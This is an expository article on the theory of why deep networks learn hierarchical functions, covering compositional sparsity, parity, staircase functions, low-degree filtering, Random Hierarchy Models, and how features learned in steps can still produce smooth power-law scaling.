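Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio proved that deep networks can approximate functions built from a tree of simpler steps with far fewer parameters than shallow networks typically need. If each step takes k inputs, a deep network whose connections follow the tree can get within an error ε using a number of parameters that grows as ε^(−k/s), where s measures how smooth the steps are. For a shallow network with n inputs, the number typically grows as ε^(−n/s).

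Ignoring constant factors, with s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the deep network has to cover a two-dimensional space for each of the tree's seven steps, which takes about 10² = 100 parameters per step, or 700 in total. The shallow network takes about 10⁸, because a method that ignores the tree has to cover an eight-dimensional space, and ten divisions along each axis make 10⁸ cells. With 1,000 inputs, the deep network would take about 100,000 parameters and the shallow network about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

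Parameter counts are an awkward measure for modern networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, therefore limit the overall size of the weights, K, and put no limit on the network's width. For a function of 1,024 inputs with a bounded slope, their error bound falls as K^(−0.00008). If the function is a binary tree of steps with bounded slope, the bound falls much faster, as K^(−0.017). This is still very loose, since halving the bound would take a K about 2⁶⁰ times as large. The bound also shows only that a good network exists within the weight limit, not that gradient descent finds it.

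### Is the class too broad?

Poggio also argues that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently computable" means that the running time grows only as a power of the input's length and of the number of digits of precision. The argument is short:

1. A program that runs this fast takes a moderate number of elementary steps.
2. Each elementary step depends on only a few bits.
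3. Writing out all the steps gives a circuit of moderate size, in which each gate has few inputs.
4. A small piece of neural network can replace each gate.

If all practical functions are compositionally sparse, compositional sparsity can't explain why networks learn some of them and not others. Parity is a good test because it is compositionally sparse but gives gradient descent no partial correlations to build on. In a slightly harder version, each of d inputs is +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k secretly chosen inputs.

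Gradient descent struggles to find the right subset even when the examples almost certainly rule out every other one. 40 inputs have 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, and a wrong subset gives the right answer on a random example half the time. After 50 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits them all is below 2⁴⁰/2⁵⁰, or about 0.1%. A computer can then find the right subset quickly by treating the examples as simultaneous equations.

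Parity is therefore a counterexample to Poggio's claim that gradient descent avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters isn't exponential. He also makes a more careful claim, that a network can learn the whole function by learning its steps separately if the data reveal the relations within each step. For parity, the examples would have to include intermediate products such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, so that each new product depends on just two known values and is easy to learn. Ordinary labelled examples of parity don't include these products.

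Ciphers are an even harder case for the broad claim. They are compositionally sparse because computers can evaluate them quickly, but their designers intend them to be impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

Poggio proposes a test of the theory: engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers with little loss of performance. Success wouldn't confirm much, because the theorem implies only that some sparse network computes the function, not that training produces one. Poggio also notes that training often needs large, dense networks.

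### Staircases

In 2022 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz described the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if you can order its terms so that each adds at most one new variable to those already used. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has it, but x₁x₂x₃ alone doesn't, because its only term introduces three variables at once. For functions of a few variables, they found the property to be necessary and nearly sufficient for gradient descent to succeed in the two-layer networks they studied.

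A single neuron shows why. Suppose it outputs σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth function, and that training has just begun, so the network's output is still close to zero. The weight wᵢ then changes in proportion to the average of f(x) xᵢ σ′(w·x), where f is the function to learn. For small weights,

σ′(w·x) ≈ c₀ + c₁(w·x) + ½c₂(w·x)²

where the c's are constants. If the inputs are independent coin flips, most terms average to zero. The table gives the largest one left for each weight.

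| Weight | Rate for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Rate for x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | c₀ | c₂w₂w₃ |
| w₂ | c₁w₁ | c₂w₁w₃ |
| w₃ | c₂w₁(w₂ + w₃) | c₂w₁w₂ |

Suppose all the constants are 1 and the weights start at 0.01. For the staircase, w₁ grows at a rate of 1 from the start. Once it reaches 0.5, w₂ grows at a rate of about 0.5, and as w₂ grows, w₃ speeds up too. For the product alone, every weight starts growing at a rate of 0.0001. An average over P examples is off by roughly 1/√P, so it would take about 100 million examples to distinguish that rate from zero.

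The staircase and the product both contain x₁x₂x₃, so a high-degree term isn't hard to learn in itself. The staircase's lower-degree terms make it learnable because the network can build on them. Later work defines the leap as the largest number of new variables that any one step requires. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the product.

### Low-degree filtering

The staircase result covers two-layer networks. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, extend the same idea to many layers with a simplified procedure called Neural LoFi. Let z be the current representation of an input, which at the start is the input itself, and let y be the label, shifted to average zero. For each layer, the procedure does the following:

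1. It averages yz over the training examples, which gives the direction that best predicts the label linearly.
2. It averages the products y zᵢzⱼ for every pair of entries, which gives a table C.
3. It finds the directions v for which the average of y(v·z)² is furthest from zero. These are the leading eigenvectors of C.
4. It keeps the linear direction and the strongest of the others, and discards the rest of the representation.
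5. It mixes the kept features at random and applies a nonlinear function, which produces the next layer's z.

A linear readout of the last layer then gives the answer. No error signal passes backwards through the layers.

For example, if the label is x₁x₂, the only nonzero entries of C pair x₁ with x₂, and the procedure finds the features x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The absolute value of x₁ + x₂ is 1 + x₁x₂, so the next layer can easily produce the label. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, every entry of C averages to zero, and the procedure keeps only noise.

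Dandi and colleagues derive these steps from gradient descent in a special case, where each layer's weights start much smaller than those of the layer before and training has only just begun. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights then grow fastest along the leading eigenvectors of C. They hypothesize that this case approximates ordinary training well, and they test the hypothesis by experiment.

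Patterns of higher degree matter less at first because a neuron with random weights overlaps less with each of them. If the representation has m independent entries, the space of degree-k patterns has about mᵏ dimensions, and the neuron's squared overlap with any one pattern is about m⁻ᵏ. With m = 100, that is 1 in 10,000 for pairs and 1 in a million for triples.

A feature φ becomes learnable when its real correlation with the label clearly exceeds the chance correlations among all the features that the layer could choose:

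|average of yφ²| ≫ r√(D/n)

where n is the number of examples, D is roughly the number of independent candidates left, and r is the scale of those that fluctuate most. With r = 1, D = 100 and a correlation of 0.1, n has to be well above 10,000. Halving the correlation quadruples this number.

Under this criterion, rare features are generally harder to learn. If φ is either 0 or 1 and y is either −1 or +1, the correlation can't exceed the feature's density, so a feature active on 0.1% of inputs has a correlation of at most 0.001. If nothing else changes, making a perfectly predictive feature ten times rarer therefore raises the number of examples needed a hundredfold. Training should tend to find dense features before sparse ones, whichever layer they belong to.

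Depth helps if each layer makes the next useful feature visible in this way, a property Dandi and colleagues call low-degree compositionality. In their solvable example, about √d hidden variables are quadratic functions of d random inputs, and the label is a quadratic function of those variables. The label is therefore a degree-four function of the inputs, and a method with fixed features needs about d⁴ examples to learn it. Neural LoFi needs somewhat more than d^2.5. For d = 100, these are 100 million and 100,000 examples, ignoring constants.

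### Comparison with trained networks

Dandi and colleagues tested Neural LoFi on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. With little data, or early in training, it matched or beat gradient descent in both fully connected and convolutional networks. With more data and more steps, gradient descent overtook it.

When a four-layer network was trained one layer at a time, the layer in training developed features that overlapped increasingly with those Neural LoFi had chosen for it. These clean steps disappeared when all the layers were trained together. Neural LoFi therefore describes layer-by-layer training better than it describes the way people usually train networks.

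The test of the learnability criterion used only Neural LoFi's own features. Individual features stabilised near the predicted number of examples, judged against the ones Neural LoFi found using 60,000 images. This supports the statistics behind the criterion, but it doesn't show that a network trained by gradient descent acquires the same features at the same points.

In the convolutional version, the first-layer filters included a colour detector and several edge detectors, much like those in trained networks. One feature responded to edges and contrast in general near the input, but only to more structured patterns in later layers. This looks like the selectivity in the standard picture, but the evidence is activation maps for a few test images, which don't measure density.

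### A proof for random hierarchies

The Random Hierarchy Model suits this approach because its groups of symbols are related to the class at every level. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* gives a proof in which the number of examples grows roughly as m^L, where m is the number of synonyms per symbol and L is the number of levels. This matches the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues.

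The network in the proof has one layer for each level, and gradient descent trains the layers separately, starting at the input. Each layer works like this:

1. It converts a group of s symbols into a long list of fixed random sines and cosines. Different groups get nearly perpendicular lists.
2. A trainable table of weights uses this list to predict the class from the first group alone. Later layers play no part yet.
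3. After training, the output approximates the probability of each class given the group. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same output.
4. The outputs become the symbols of the next level.

Training the whole network at once would be a hard optimisation problem, with many places where training could get stuck. Here, each layer is instead a ridge regression, which has a single best solution that gradient descent reliably finds. Step 1 keeps small errors from growing from layer to layer, because it sends nearly identical outputs to nearly identical lists and keeps distinct ones apart.

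The proof assumes that the learner knows where each group begins and ends, that no group stands for two symbols, and that every possible group is reasonably common. It also assumes that groups that aren't synonyms differ enough in their class probabilities. The researchers show that randomly drawn rules meet this last condition with high probability in one range of sizes, if the first symbol of each group is equally likely to be any symbol.

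The bound shows how the number of examples needed grows, but its estimates are far too high in practice. It multiplies m^L by further factors, including v²m²sL, where v is the number of symbols. In the case with 16.8 million possible strings, that factor alone is about 25,000, which brings the bound to about 12.6 million examples before any constants, while networks needed only about 4,096. The proof also covers only half of the conjecture about depth, since it doesn't show that shallow networks must fail.

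### Sharp steps and smooth curves

The error of large models usually falls smoothly, as a power of the amount of data, though it might be expected to fall in jumps if networks acquire features one at a time. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how acquiring features one at a time can still produce a smooth decline.

Their model resembles the solvable example for Neural LoFi, but the hidden features have unequal effects on the label. The i-th feature's strength is proportional to i^(−γ), so a larger γ means a steeper decline. A spectral method like Neural LoFi's can detect a feature once its strength exceeds the noise, which falls as 1/√n with n training examples. Detecting the i-th feature therefore takes i^(2γ) times as many examples as detecting the strongest one. With γ = 1, the tenth feature takes 100 times as many.

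At any point, the error is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of the features still missing. With n examples, the method has found a number of features proportional to n^(1/(2γ)). Adding up the rest gives an error proportional to

n^(−1 + 1/(2γ))

when γ is above ½. For γ = 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold. Each feature appears abruptly, but there are so many small steps that the total looks smooth.

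Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that a feature appears once the amount of data exceeds its threshold, and that this method can't find it with substantially less. The power law depends on both results, because without the second, weak features might appear early and lower the error sooner. For γ above ½, they prove the law only when the label is a linear function of the last hidden variable, and conjecture it for nonlinear functions. In simulations with γ = 0.4, the features appeared in the predicted order, though the steps were somewhat blurred.

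The features that produce the smooth curve all belong to one level, and the method finds them in order of strength. The hierarchy lets learning begin with less data. The power law comes from the features' unequal strengths, which Wortsman Zurich and colleagues set by hand. The same mechanism may explain how real models scale, but they don't test it on any. Their inputs are random numbers, and they give the method the form of the hierarchy in advance.

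### When higher layers repair lower ones

Neural LoFi and the proof for random hierarchies both finish one layer before starting the next. This can go wrong if a lower layer tries to explain something that only a higher layer can represent. For example, suppose three inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, the useful low-level feature is h = x₁ + x₂, and the answer is

y = h + 0.5·h·x₃.

The first layer can only add up its inputs, so its best fit to y is 1.25h + 0.5x₃ − 0.25, which mixes h with x₃. If the second layer can only add multiples of this feature, its product with x₃, and a constant, it cannot produce y. Training both layers together can fix this. Once the second layer accounts for the product, including x₃ in the first layer no longer improves the fit, and training can remove it.

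Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li named this process backward feature correction. They studied very deep networks that learn functions made of nested quadratic steps. According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models*, they include an example in which layer-by-layer training fails, and their proof needs a highly specialised algorithm. Their work therefore supports the idea that joint training can repair lower layers, but their proof doesn't cover ordinary training.

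Random hierarchies avoid the problem because the choice between synonyms is independent of everything else in the string. Once a layer has identified which symbol a group stands for, the group contains no further information about the class, so the layer can't learn anything misleading from it. Photographs don't necessarily have this independence.

A strict layer-by-layer method can also discard a feature that a later layer needs. On the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, Neural LoFi's first layer finds x₁ and x₂. But x₃ has no correlation with the label by itself or in a pair, so the first layer drops it unless it happens to keep spare directions. The second layer could have detected that x₃ matters if the first had kept it. Joint training can return to the first layer and add x₃.

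The CIFAR-10 experiments give some evidence that this matters in practice. Jointly trained networks needed less data and fewer steps to overtake Neural LoFi than networks trained one layer at a time. This is consistent with backward correction, but joint training differs in other ways too, and Dandi and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. They list backward correction as something their theory still lacks.

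### Learning from one's own higher-level variables

All these methods compare features with a fixed target, such as a class label. In a deep hierarchy, that target may be far from the features a network has to learn. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* studies networks that instead predict their own higher-level variables, and finds that the amount of data they need barely depends on depth.

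In the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of examples needed depends on how many rules separate a group of symbols from the target. Each rule involves a choice among m synonyms, which weakens the relation between the group and the target and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. With class labels, L rules separate the bottom groups from the class. With hidden tokens as targets, the lowest level is easy to learn, but the path gets longer at each higher level, and the total number of examples needed grows as v·m^(L+1).

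This growth is slower than the factor of m² per level in Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, because the network can use lower-level variables it has already found as context. But the prediction target is still a token at the bottom of the tree.

If the network also predicts variables at the level it has just reached, the path involves three rules at every level. It goes up from one group to its parent symbol, up again to the grandparent's rule, and down to a symbol in a neighbouring group. The requirement is then v·m³. The table compares the three targets for v = 32 symbols, 32 classes and m = 8 synonyms, ignoring constants and logarithms.

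| Levels | Predicting the class | Predicting tokens | Predicting own variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,000 | 131,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 131,000 | 1.0 million | 16,000 |
| 6 | 8.4 million | 67 million | 16,000 |

The researchers prove this for a clustering algorithm:

1. For every group of symbols, it counts which symbols appear in a neighbouring group.
2. It puts groups with similar counts in one cluster, since synonyms have the same neighbours.
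3. It replaces each group with the name of its cluster, which gives a shorter string.
4. It repeats this on the new string.

The algorithm recovers every level except the class. Unlabelled strings don't reveal which top-level groups share a class, so the last step requires about v·m labelled examples.

Experiments agreed with the predicted exponent of 3. The number of examples that the clustering algorithm needed grew as m^(3.1 ± 0.3). For a stack of small neural networks that did the same job, the exponent was 2.9, and the number of examples needed stayed the same from three levels to seven. The stack still worked when the researchers stopped error signals from passing between its modules, so this kind of learning doesn't depend on using errors in later modules to correct earlier ones.

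The most informative test used data2vec, an existing method not designed for this task. It trains a "student" network on strings with some symbols hidden. The student must predict the internal representations of a "teacher", which receives the whole string and whose weights are a running average of the student's. With four levels, data2vec's requirement grew as m^2.8, while that of same-sized transformers trained to predict hidden tokens grew as m^5, as expected.

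In the researchers' explanation, the student first learns the lowest-level variables, which then enter the teacher's representations and become targets themselves. In support, they found that data2vec needed about the same number of examples to give synonyms similar representations at each of the three hidden levels. They conclude that stacking several such methods is largely redundant.

That conclusion is well supported for these artificial strings, but not yet for text or photographs. The researchers suggest comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on real data as the training set grows, and expect the largest difference when data are scarce. The theorem also assumes that different symbols have clearly different neighbours. If every symbol had the same neighbours equally often, the counts in the first step would all be alike, and the algorithm could not use them to form clusters.
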